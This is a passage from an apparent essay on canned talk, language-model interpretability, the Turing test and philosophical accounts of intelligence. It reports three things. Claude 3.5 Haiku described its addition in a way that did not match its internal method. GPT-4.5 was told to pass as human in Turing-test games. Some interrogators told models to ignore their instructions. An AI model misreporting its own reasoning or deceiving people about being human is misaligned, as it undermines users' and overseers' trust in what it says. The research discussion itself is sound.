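In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it produced replies. They identified *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable idea such as Texas or capital cities, and traced how some features activate others. They checked the result by switching features off or replacing them with others and seeing what the model then produced.

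In one test, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for state capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The sentence, or one very like it, might have been in its training data, but a stored answer about Dallas would not have changed in this way. They also found that the model used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside this combination of facts.

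In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Although the model produces one token at a time, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had produced a word of the second line. These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues put the feature for a different word into 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. Lashley used the same sort of evidence against chains of reflexes.

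Whether other models do this seems to depend on their size. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The rhyme changed only when he interfered just before the rhyming word, not when he interfered at the line break. He thinks this limits the earlier finding rather than refuting it, partly because his tools for finding features were cruder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters did settle on a rhyme in advance, but showed little sign of building the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to describe the successes.

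### "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

Other experiments have found models responding to the grammatical pattern of a question instead of its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

To find out how this happens, they gave three sizes of one model extra training on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different sentence pattern for each subject. Afterwards the models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly. When the experimenters replaced key words with their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the models still gave the original answer at least 90 per cent of the time. With random words, as in the question about clouds, they gave it no more than 28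 per cent of the time.

Answering "France" to a garbled question isn't necessarily foolish, since a person might guess the same if a foreigner with little English asked it. But when Shaib and colleagues asked for the same facts using a sentence pattern that belonged to another subject, the models' success rate fell to between 40 and 51 per cent, which is harder to excuse. The facts had not changed, so the models had been relying on the pattern to find them. The experiment was designed to encourage this mistake, but the team also found signs of it in models that others had trained, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

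Models can also have the facts they need but fail to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but usually failed when asked "What is the birthday of X's friend?" The Dallas example therefore shows that one model can combine facts, but models do not always do so. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models frequently take shortcuts.

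### The charge of parroting

In 2021 Emily Bender and her colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". People now use the phrase for the view that a model only recombines pieces of text according to how often they occur together, without understanding what they mean. The Paris experiments look like good evidence for this view.

The usual answer is that a store of replies does not contain the reason for giving a particular one in a new context. A language model that had read earlier in the conversation that the road climbs from the bridge could connect this with the driver's question and answer "No, it's uphill". It would then be choosing the reply itself, a task that A.L.I.C.E. left to its botmasters. Calling the result "recombination" doesn't explain how the model found the right combination.

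Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tried to test the two explanations against each other. They described invented languages to several models in ordinary English, without examples, and asked for text that followed the rules. The rules were odd enough that familiar word patterns would usually lead to the wrong answer. Each rule they report on was clearly followed by at least one model, and a few outputs exactly matched the answer key for a difficult translation. The models also kept reverting towards ordinary-sounding text. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that patterns of which words go together can't be the whole explanation, but say they have not shown that models understand as people do.

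That seems right to me only for the strong version of the charge, in which a model has only the tendency of certain words to appear near each other to go on. The features for Texas and the invented languages are hard to reconcile with that version. A more modest critic can accept both results and still say, as Minsky said of A.L.I.C.E., that the program doesn't know anything about the world. A model may have learned how people talk about hills and sore feet, and may use this sensibly, without ever having had a body. None of these experiments tests whether lacking a body matters, since in all of them the model reads and produces text.

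### Why this doesn't settle how people talk

Language models produce fluent conversation by choosing each word based on the words before it, so the fluency of human conversation is no longer a reason to think that people retrieve their replies. Before these models existed, someone who thought conversation was canned could ask how else a machine might produce fluent talk.

It doesn't follow that people do what the models do, as an example from Lindsey and colleagues shows. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it answered "95". One set of features estimated that the total was near 92, while another recorded that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school. It had learned from people's writing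 how they explain addition, but had learned a different way of doing it. Anyone who judged by the answer and the explanation would have concluded that it added like a person.

The sum also has something in common with the way speakers use ready-made phrases. The model had memorised which final digit results from adding 6 and 9, and it used this small lookup table within a larger calculation. The same entry helped it complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, which was 1995 because the volumes counted up from 1959. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had found a similar mixture in four other models, which added up the effects of many simple rules and used neither a stored list of answers nor a general method. A system can therefore store parts of an answer and still work out the whole, and in people too the amount of each has to be measured.

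*What's the plan?* (2026) notes that people plan words ahead and reports signs of planning in 23 open models too. But the people in Bögels and colleagues' quiz began preparing an answer before the question had ended, whereas a chatbot normally starts its reply once the whole message has arrived.

The measurements of copying can't easily be repeated on a human speaker either, because nobody has a record of everything one person has heard and read. Barmina and colleagues could search everything their models had learned from. The closest thing to that for a person, the recordings and diary of a two-year-old's speech, covered six weeks.

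## What does passing the Turing test show?

If a student recites a proof correctly, the teacher can't search the student's memory to see whether the words came from a textbook, so the teacher asks questions about the proof. In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested questioning machines in the same way.

Turing was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Jefferson added that making a machine merely signal such feelings would be "an easy contrivance". Turing replied that nobody can check other people's feelings directly either, and we usually settle for "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then compared his game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination, which he said people use to find out whether somebody really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

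In Turing's imaginary viva, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks whether Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, reminds it of Christmas, and it says "in a way". The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine says it doesn't think the examiner is serious, because people take "a winter's day" to mean a typical one.

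The first line of the sonnet is Shakespeare's, so the machine may have copied the whole poem. The viva is still useful, because a machine that had only copied the poem would have trouble with the questions. "It wouldn't scan" could be a stock answer to anyone who suggests changing a line of verse. The answer about Christmas is much harder to prepare, since it depends on two things the examiner has just said and on why people compare each other to days. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up answers like these, Jefferson would not call it an easy contrivance. Turing took that phrase to mean something like a machine with a recording of a person reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on now and then.

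### Was Turing a behaviourist?

Many readers have thought Turing was offering a behaviourist account of thinking. Wolfe Mays, a colleague at Manchester, said so in 1952, and Block and Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, later read him in much the same way. If they are right, Turing held that anything that talks as a thinking person does is thinking, and Block's imaginary machine is a counterexample to his view.

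In his introduction to a reprint of the paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Turing never meant to define thinking. Turing called success in the game a "criterion", and said in a 1952 radio discussion that he was not trying to give a definition. Turing also allowed that a thinking machine might fail because its thinking was very different from a person's, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. Copeland compares success in the game to breathing without help, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which would lose as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine.

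This matters because Block's machine refutes only a definition of thinking. If Turing claimed only that whatever does well in the game in fact thinks, a table that could never exist is no objection. Copeland finds nothing in the text to show that Turing claimed more. Turing may also have seen the point. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman objected that a computer could analyse every possible game of chess only if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this question of time.

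Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, goes further and denies that Turing was a behaviourist. She points out that the game records what the interrogator decides, which is a roundabout way to measure a machine's behaviour, since the interrogator may be gullible. She also asks why a behaviourist would require the machine to deceive anyone, or put a human rival beside it, when it would be simpler to set the machine some problems. Her third reason is a 1948 report in which Turing described an early version of the game for chess players and called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. One person might see intelligence in a machine, and another, who had worked out its rules, might not.

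The 1948 remark is the best of these reasons, because a strict behaviourist could hardly say that the same behaviour is intelligent to one observer and unintelligent to another. A behaviourist could, however, explain why the test has an interrogator and a human rival. Somebody has to decide what counts as a sensible reply, and Block himself doubted that anyone could write the standard down.

Proudfoot thinks Turing treated intelligence rather as some philosophers treat colour, when they say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Her version for machines, in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game that may touch on almost any subject. "In the actual world" excludes the giant table, as it does for Copeland. "Average" excludes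 experts on machines, who might know too much about the rules.

The philosopher James Moor proposed another reading, in which a pass is evidence that the machine thinks. On this view, we believe that other people think because this explains what they do, and a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us the same kind of reason to believe that it thinks. Proudfoot objects that Turing was not trying to find out how the machine produced its answers. When Newman said that the rules did not allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the method, Turing agreed. He added that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

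Proudfoot may well be right about what Turing meant. But whether a speaker is retrieving replies is a question about how the replies are produced, and Moor's reading is more useful for answering it. Moor's reading is also closer to the viva, where the examiner asks about the winter's day to tell understanding from parroting. On Proudfoot's reading, it is hard to say what is wrong with a parrot that nobody ever catches, other than that no such parrot exists.

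### Questions that a stock reply can't answer

If passing the test is evidence of intelligence, the strength of that evidence depends on the questions. An interrogator who types "Good morning" and gets "Good morning" back learns almost nothing, because A.L.I.C.E., a language model and a person would all give that reply.

Wallace complained that the judges at the Loebner contests asked his program, A.L.I.C.E., things like what the letter M looks like upside down. This is a good question because people don't ask it in ordinary conversation. A person who has never heard it before can picture the letter, or draw one and turn the paper round, and answer "a W". A.L.I.C.E. could give that answer only if a botmaster had foreseen the question.

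The trick works only once, though, because a botmaster could add the question and its answer to the program the day after the contest. "A W" would then be as canned as "No, who won?" So the next judge should ask a question that builds on it, such as what the word MOW would look like on a sign hung upside down. It would still say MOW, because the letters change places as well as turning over. A botmaster could add this too, but there are many words, and a judge needs only one that nobody has entered.

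A judge can also ask a question that depends on something said earlier. Suppose she mentions that she is allergic to nuts, chats about her holidays, and later asks whether she should try the marzipan. The answer depends on the earlier remark and on knowing that marzipan contains almonds. Neither remark would seem odd at a party, and the driver at the bus stop asked this kind of question without meaning to test anybody, so Wallace's complaint doesn't apply to it.

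However, witnesses can dodge questions. "Haha, that's random" fits almost any strange question, and a person might say it too. Turing expected the machine to use such tactics, and wrote that if the interrogator set it sums, it would deliberately make mistakes because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. An interrogator therefore has to notice how often a witness avoids questions, as well as how well it answers them.

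### Five minutes with two strangers

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful Turing tests of language models. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2024) describes an early version, in which each interrogator talked to a single witness for five minutes. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be a person 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent, but they judged real people to be people only 67 per cent of the time.

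In 2025 Jones and Bergen moved to Turing's three-party arrangement (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel. Each interrogator held two conversations side by side on a screen, one with a person and one with a program, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would pick the program half the time. The table gives the share of games in which they picked it, across 1,023 games.

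| Program | Undergraduates | Online panel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without a character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was then one of OpenAI's newest models, and LLaMa came from Meta. When GPT-4.5 had a character to play, interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person. Without a character, they chose the real person nearly two times in three, even though GPT-4.5's instructions said it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human.

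The character was an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture and used slang. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier report of the experiment, gives the model's instructions, which were to keep most replies under five words and not to display wide knowledge. This is close to a description of canned talk, since most ready-made replies, such as "Fine, thanks" or "Good for you", are under five words long. So the model did best when its instructions suppressed much of what distinguishes it from A.L.I.C.E.

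The interrogators made this easier. In 61 per cent of the games they made small talk, asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. In 19 per cent they asked the witness outright whether it was human. Only 12 per cent of the games included the kind of questions Turing imagined, about knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather and human experiences such as being in love were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of people describing such things.

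The interrogators who were right most often were those who typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for getting a model to drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. This gives some support to the Loebner judges' use of upside-down letters, but few interrogators tried these things, and those who did may have been better at the game anyway. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the online panel and were right more often, but they were also right more often with almost any other strategy. Their advantage may have come from sharing a campus with the human witnesses, which let them ask about places to have lunch.

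When interrogators explained their choices, they mostly mentioned the witness's style or the flow of the conversation. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human was that it lacked knowledge any AI would have had. Turing's machine had to make mistakes in arithmetic to pass, and language models now have to avoid showing much of their knowledge of other subjects too.

In nearly a quarter of ELIZA's games, interrogators chose the 1960s program over a living person as the human, often because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. This is a problem for Proudfoot's reading, on which the game shows whether a machine appears *intelligent* to an average interrogator, because these interrogators were not judging intelligence. Bergen similarly told UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

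### Longer tests and harder ones

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people and a fixed time of fifteen minutes to address the most obvious complaint, that five minutes is too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same character. The typical conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the five-minute version, where an interrogator sent each witness about four. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the person in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The extra time made ELIZA easier to spot but did not expose the language models.

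Other teams have changed the language or the medium. In May 2026, researchers at Tampere University ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that it passed, though only 36 people completed the experiment. Speech has proved harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best spoken system for a person about 38 per cent of the time in English, against 87 per cent for human speakers. In Chinese the figures were 37 and 70 per cent. The systems tested included GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. It makes sense that speech is harder, because tone and timing carry information that typing leaves out, as the students who labelled "yeah" in the telephone calls found.

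*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges. The tasks included conversation, describing pictures, associating words and estimating colours. The study found that AI systems were getting closer to people across these tasks. The tasks other than conversation give a program less opportunity to pass by making small talk.

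*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing proposed a thought experiment about what computers could become, and that practical contests such as Loebner's took it too literally. Turing described several versions of the game, which suggests that he was illustrating an argument rather than specifying a procedure. If so, there is no single Turing test for a machine to pass or fail. Experimenters can still learn from running a version of the game if they say what it measures.

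Jones himself told Popular Science (*ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*) that one of the main criticisms of the test was its "super behaviorist perspective on what intelligence is", and that people might want to add other conditions. He and Bergen do not think a model could win by superficial tricks alone. A trick of style might keep a program from standing out, they argue, but to win half its games it must seem more human than half of the real people it meets.

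That argument works only if the human witnesses show what people can do. When an interrogator asks what somebody did today, a tired student may type "not much, just class", which sets no standard that a program could fail to meet. Jones and Bergen partly concede this when they say that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

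### "Only one is a black box"

The largest claim made for language models, that they already have human-level intelligence, does not depend on small talk. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger's reply, they argued that Turing would have accepted today's systems as intelligent because the systems can do many of the clever things that people do and are not limited to one kind of task. The blogger thought they got some details wrong, such as slipping from "general intelligence" to the loaded term "artificial general intelligence", but had more doubts about the question than about their answer.

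Success across very different tasks is better evidence against canned replies than any number of conversations about the weather. A system that can do this, which Descartes thought no machine could, must have some way of producing answers that nobody prepared.

In *AI and the human mind*, a short letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues had treated people and language models as two black boxes and compared their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box, because we don't yet know how it works, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. He argues that this principle is enough to explain what a model does, without bringing in understanding or intelligence. He would accept that a machine had human-level intelligence only if there were evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain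 its behaviour.

No machine could meet that condition, since whatever a machine does, its mechanism does. Applied to people, it implies that they would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works. In 1952 Turing described the same temptation to call a process "donkey-work" rather than thinking once we can see how it works. Vannacci can answer that people would still count as intelligent because we formed the concept of intelligence from them, but then the difference between people and machines depends on where the word came from, not on what the mechanism does.

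Saying that a model "predicts the next token" also explains less than it seems to. It is true of a model that copies a software licence and of one that works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. To tell these apart, we have to look at how the model arrived at its prediction. Vannacci has a stronger case when he says that we can't tell from behaviour alone what produced it.

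### What a pass rules out

If a machine talks sensibly for several minutes with someone free to ask anything, it isn't using a complete table of replies, as Shieber showed. It is also unlikely to be a program like ELIZA, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine in more than three-quarters of games.

A program with a modest stock of replies and a few tricks is the harder case, and here the kind of question matters more than the number. GPT-4.5 played 254 games with its character, answering roughly a thousand messages. That would be plenty for Shieber's dartboard argument if the messages had been a fair sample of everything a person could say, but most of the games included small talk. We have much better reasons from outside the test to believe that GPT-4.5 does not work from a list of whole replies, such as how these models are built and the searches of their training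 text.

Passing the test also doesn't show whether the machine arrives at its replies as people do, or whether it feels anything. Turing accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

If people talk in canned responses, a short test is even less informative. Suppose Wallace is right that strangers making small talk at parties mostly give stock replies. A program with the same stock would then sound just like them, and interrogators would pick it as the human half the time, so it would pass. The result would show that the program and the people were equally good at something that required little thought. It would not show that the people could do nothing more, because nobody had asked them to.

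An experimenter could check this by replacing the machine with a second person who may reply only with phrases from a printed list of a few hundred common ones. If the interrogators ask about her day and her favourite films, she might last the full five minutes. If one of them asks whether she could manage the walk from the bridge on that foot, she will probably have to choose between "Yes, thank you" and "Sorry, I don't know", and the interrogator may notice that neither reply mentions the hill.

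## If much talk is automatic, does the word intelligence still mean anything?

A person who may reply only from a printed list of phrases will soon sound stupid, but she could still talk intelligently if she put the list down. People at parties often talk as if they were using such a list, and Wallace concluded that they are mostly not intelligent.

Suppose Helen is at a party, saying "Lovely to see you", "Busy, you know how it is" and "Uh-huh" while wondering whether she turned the oven off. An acquaintance tells her that his sixteen-year-old daughter wants to leave school and train as a diver. "Oh, lovely," says Helen. Then she sees his face and says, "Sorry, I wasn't listening. She wants to do what?" He tells her again and adds, "You left at sixteen. What would you have wanted your mother to say?" Nobody has ever asked Helen this. She thinks for a moment and says, "I'd have wanted her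 to ask me what I thought the job was like. I had no idea."

The argument about canned talk opens with the premise that people converse by giving stored responses. Helen's first forty minutes fit this premise, but her last answer doesn't.

### Counting the remarks

Wallace would say that the forty minutes are typical and the last answer is rare. His strongest argument is that people judge themselves by their better moments. If a friend asks Helen the next day what she talked about, she will mention the diver, because she has forgotten the rest. A recording of the party might show one composed answer for every hundred stock ones.

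The figure of 99.999999 per cent for the automatic part of a person comes from Timothy Leary, the psychologist famous for promoting LSD, whom Wallace quotes with approval. Leary reported that when he asked people how much of their behaviour was robotic, sophisticated people said about half and total robots said none. This is a joke, but it turns any denial into further evidence for the claim. Leary also thought that people become freer as they learn how automated they are, which they could hardly do unless the small part that isn't automatic could change the rest.

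Wallace thought that the part of talk that isn't automatic, possibly a "spark of creativity", was not very important for being human. Yet at the party, someone used it to deal with the only question that mattered much to anybody that evening.

He wrote that some observers think we learn nothing about ourselves from the pretence in Turing's game. He preferred what he called the "inescapable alternative conclusion", that people are for the most part not really intelligent. Another possibility is that a program that keeps up the pretence with stock replies explains a good deal about how Helen got through forty minutes, but very little about how she answered the question about her mother.

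Wallace's "for the most part" also makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds. If it means that most of what people say at parties takes no thought, he may well be right. But the argument's other premise is about things that *only* give stored responses, and one composed answer is enough to show that Helen isn't such a thing.

### "People are parrots too"

More recently, when critics have called language models stochastic parrots, defenders have sometimes replied that people are parrots too. They argue that people also learn to talk from other people's sentences, and also reuse and rearrange phrases.

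This has some force as an answer to the critics. If a critic's only reason for denying that a model understands is that it builds sentences from learned patterns, the same reason would count against people. The critic then has to drop the objection or find another, such as Minsky's complaint that a program knows nothing about the world.

It is much weaker as an argument that people don't understand what they say. Turing used "parrot fashion" for a student who can recite something but can't answer questions about it. In that sense Helen was a parrot when she said "Oh, lovely", but not when she talked about her mother. One could instead call anything a parrot if it builds sentences out of learned patterns. Helen was then a parrot all evening, but so is anyone who gives a thoughtful answer to a new question, so being a parrot in this sense doesn't imply a lack of understanding. The argument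 seems alarming only if "parrot" has the wide meaning in the premise that people are parrots and the narrow one in the conclusion that they don't understand.

### Does intelligence explain anything?

Skinner objected to the word "intelligence" because he thought it describes what people do and that we then mistake the description for a cause. His objection did not depend on how often people repeat themselves. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he wrote that trait names usually begin as adjectives, and that the adjectives "give birth to nouns". People then suppose that each noun stands for a thing that produces the behaviour.

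We might do this with Helen by saying that she gave an intelligent answer, then that she has intelligence, and then that she answered well *because* of her intelligence. Our only evidence for the last remark is the answer it is supposed to explain. Arthur Staats, another behaviourist, gave the example of a school psychologist who says that Jimmy is always fighting because he is a hostile-aggressive child. If we ask how the psychologist knows that Jimmy is hostile-aggressive, the reply is that he is always fighting.

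In Skinner's view, intelligence tests don't offer a way out of the circle. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and their scores help to predict how far they will go at school. Skinner accepted that tests can predict, but in another of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts he says that the prediction is only "from effect to effect". A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure affects both the needle and the weather, but moving the needle can't bring on a storm. Similarly, Skinner thought that a child's test score and her later marks both result from her genes and her history, and that a teacher can't improve the marks by adjusting her intelligence.

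He also had a practical worry, which Robert Epstein (1994) describes in an encyclopedia article on behaviourism. If a teacher puts a child's poor work down to low intelligence, the teacher may stop looking for a better way to teach.

The barometer comparison can also be used against Skinner, because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. Something about a child may likewise affect both her score and her marks. Skinner came close to saying what it might be in a 1968 book, quoted by Epstein, where he wrote that people differ in how fast they learn and forget, and that these are presumably the main differences that intelligence tests show. He added that their nature "is not clear". If Helen learns quickly, that is a fact about her and not just about one answer, and it could help cause many of her answers.

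Not all behaviourists wanted to drop the noun "intelligence". Staats defined it as a set of basic skills, many involving language, that a child learns and that then affect how well the child learns other things. He reported experiments in which training children in such skills improved their work on new tasks and raised their scores on intelligence tests. If he is right, intelligence is a cause of later learning, and teachers can change it.

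Schlinger's argument in *The Myth of Intelligence* (2003) is closer to Skinner's than to Wallace's, although the title suggests otherwise. The myth, in his view, is that intelligence is more than a label for various kinds of behaviour in their contexts. He blames psychologists for treating it as a faculty that each person has in a more or less fixed amount. He calls this reification, treating an abstraction as a thing, and says that it also involves circular reasoning. He wants psychologists to study the behaviour itself and the circumstances in which it occurs, and expects this to lead to better ways of teaching intelligent behaviour. Such teaching is possible only if intelligent behaviour exists, so his argument doesn't support the conclusion that the word applies to nobody.

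Schlinger and Skinner were also mostly concerned with the sense in which one pupil is more intelligent than another, whereas the argument about canned talk is over whether people think at all. Even if schools gave up intelligence tests, we could still ask whether Helen had thought about the man's question.

Skinner's objection may not apply to the everyday word in any case. It assumes that ordinary people use psychological words to name inner causes, which Lazzeri (2017) disputes in *The Place of Ordinary Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis*. A guest who says that Helen gave an intelligent answer may be praising the answer without any theory of what produced it.

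### Intelligence as a way of doing things

Gilbert Ryle built an account of the mind on a similar thought. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Ryle's The Concept of Mind, Chapter 2* (2016), when we credit people with qualities of mind we are talking about what they do and say, not about "occult episodes" that cause it. Ryle directed his regress argument at one such episode, a prior act of theorising.

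In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argues that an action is intelligent because of how the person does it, not because of a hidden event behind it. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal can perform its tricks without a mistake, but we don't call either intelligent for it. Intelligent people, he says, apply standards as well as meet them, and are "ready to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve upon successes". One of his examples is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, who tests each step and is prepared to slip. Someone walking along a pavement from habit does neither. Ryle thought that each habitual performance copies the one before, whereas people acting intelligently change what they do because of how it went last time.

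Helen's "Oh, lovely" was a copy of something she had said many times. Then she saw that it had gone wrong and said so, asked the man to repeat himself, and used what she remembered of being sixteen to answer him. On Ryle's account, her intelligence consisted in doing these things, not in something that happened during the pause and then caused the answer. She may have thought silently during the pause, but a quick answer that fitted the question as well would have been no less intelligent.

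Ryle can therefore reject the argument's opening premise without a theory of what goes on in Helen's head. People notice and correct mistakes, and a speaker who could only repeat stored replies would not. He can also answer the charge that the word "intelligence" is empty, since we use it to tell the mountaineer from the man on the pavement.

Ryle's sharp division between habit and skill has been less popular than the rest of his account. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, thinks that Ryle's attack on the idea of hidden theorising is deep and important, but argues that the division depends on confusing different senses of "automatic" and disappears once we distinguish them.

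Helen says "Busy, you know how it is" without paying attention to it, so in a weak sense the remark is automatic. But she would almost certainly not have said it if the man had begun by telling her that his wife had died. A hiccup is automatic in a stronger sense, because she would have hiccuped whatever he had told her. Wallace's half-listening guests show that talk is often automatic in the weak sense. To show that nothing in the speaker chooses the reply, he would need it to be automatic in something like the strong sense. "Oh, lovely" came nearest to this, and even then the speaker needed only a moment to see that it was wrong.

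Block notes that Ryle said his inquiry was "not into causes". Daniel Dennett defends this attitude in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* by comparing the mind with a bank account. You can know everything worth knowing about your balance with no idea how the bank's machinery tracks it. Similarly, Helen's friends can know that she is quick and tactful without knowing anything about her brain. Dennett admits that the mind is less straightforward than this.

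Block's imaginary machine looks up every reply in a list. The list could include "Oh, lovely", followed at the right moment by "Sorry, I wasn't listening". In a transcript this looks like somebody correcting a lapse, but the machine would have looked up both the lapse and the correction. Ryle might answer that the machine did not really correct anything, because we call someone intelligent only if they are responsible for their performances. That seems right, but it is hard to say why Helen is responsible for her apology and the machine isn't without mentioning how each came to make it.

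### If people had turned out to be machines

Block thought that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so he had to consider what would follow if people turned out to work like his machine. He granted that the machine would then be intelligent if "intelligent" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, much as an atheist who turned out to be God would have to admit that God exists.

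The admission does little to weaken Block's argument, because he has good reason to think that people don't work that way. Nobody had supplied Helen with an answer to the question about her mother. The experiments on how people plan what they say, and the way speakers put new words into old frames, are also evidence against the idea that people choose from a list of whole replies.

In a footnote, Block questions the theory of meaning behind this concession, a theory that comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On one version, "tiger" refers to whatever kind of thing people were applying the word to, however surprising that kind turns out to be. Block allows that tigers might be automata in some possible world, but he doubts that they could be ideas. Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who told tall stories about himself, but he couldn't have been a brick. A word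 therefore carries some minimal description, and Block would argue that a machine that only searches a list doesn't meet the minimum for "intelligence".

If Block is right that a thing that only gives stored responses is not intelligent, and people had turned out to work that way, we would have to say that nobody was intelligent. This is Wallace's conclusion. On this view, Block disagrees with Wallace about whether people do work that way.

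Block also describes a case between Helen and the machine. He imagines somebody with very little understanding and a perfect memory, like the man with an extraordinary memory whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied. This person carries on a brilliant conversation by reciting lines that a team of philosophers has supplied, so the brilliance is theirs. But Block adds in another footnote that if the man wants to seem clever, and thinks he can do so by memorising lines, he has at least a minimum of thought or reason.

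The teenage Wallace's "No, who won?" was canned, but his using it to get by in conversations about sport is also evidence that he was thinking. Helen's uh-huhs are weaker evidence of thinking, since she gave them to be polite while she worried about the oven.

### What Helen could do

Even if Wallace is right about how people usually talk, they may still be able to do better. Block distinguishes a tendency from a capacity, and we can describe both with "if" sentences. To describe somebody's tendencies, we say what she will reply if somebody makes a certain remark. To describe her capacities, we add a condition about her own state, such as that she is listening and wants to help. During the forty minutes, Helen had no tendency to answer serious questions carefully, but she kept her capacity to do so, because all she lacked was attention.

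We talk about other abilities in this way. A woman who speaks Welsh only on Sundays, to her mother, can still speak Welsh on Wednesday, and we would call her a Welsh speaker however little of her speech is in Welsh.

Block saw that this might make capacities too easy to come by, since almost anything could do almost anything if we changed it enough. His example was Jimmy Carter, the American president when he was working on the paper. There is a possible world in which surgeons have given Carter a womb, but the actual Carter did not therefore have the capacity to bear children. It was only a capacity he might have had. Similarly, A.L.I.C.E. would have had a good answer about the diver if a botmaster had written one the day before, but it did not actually have the capacity to give one. Helen did, because she needed only to hear the question again. The boundary between having a capacity and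 merely being something that might have had it is vague, and a very drunk guest might fall on either side.

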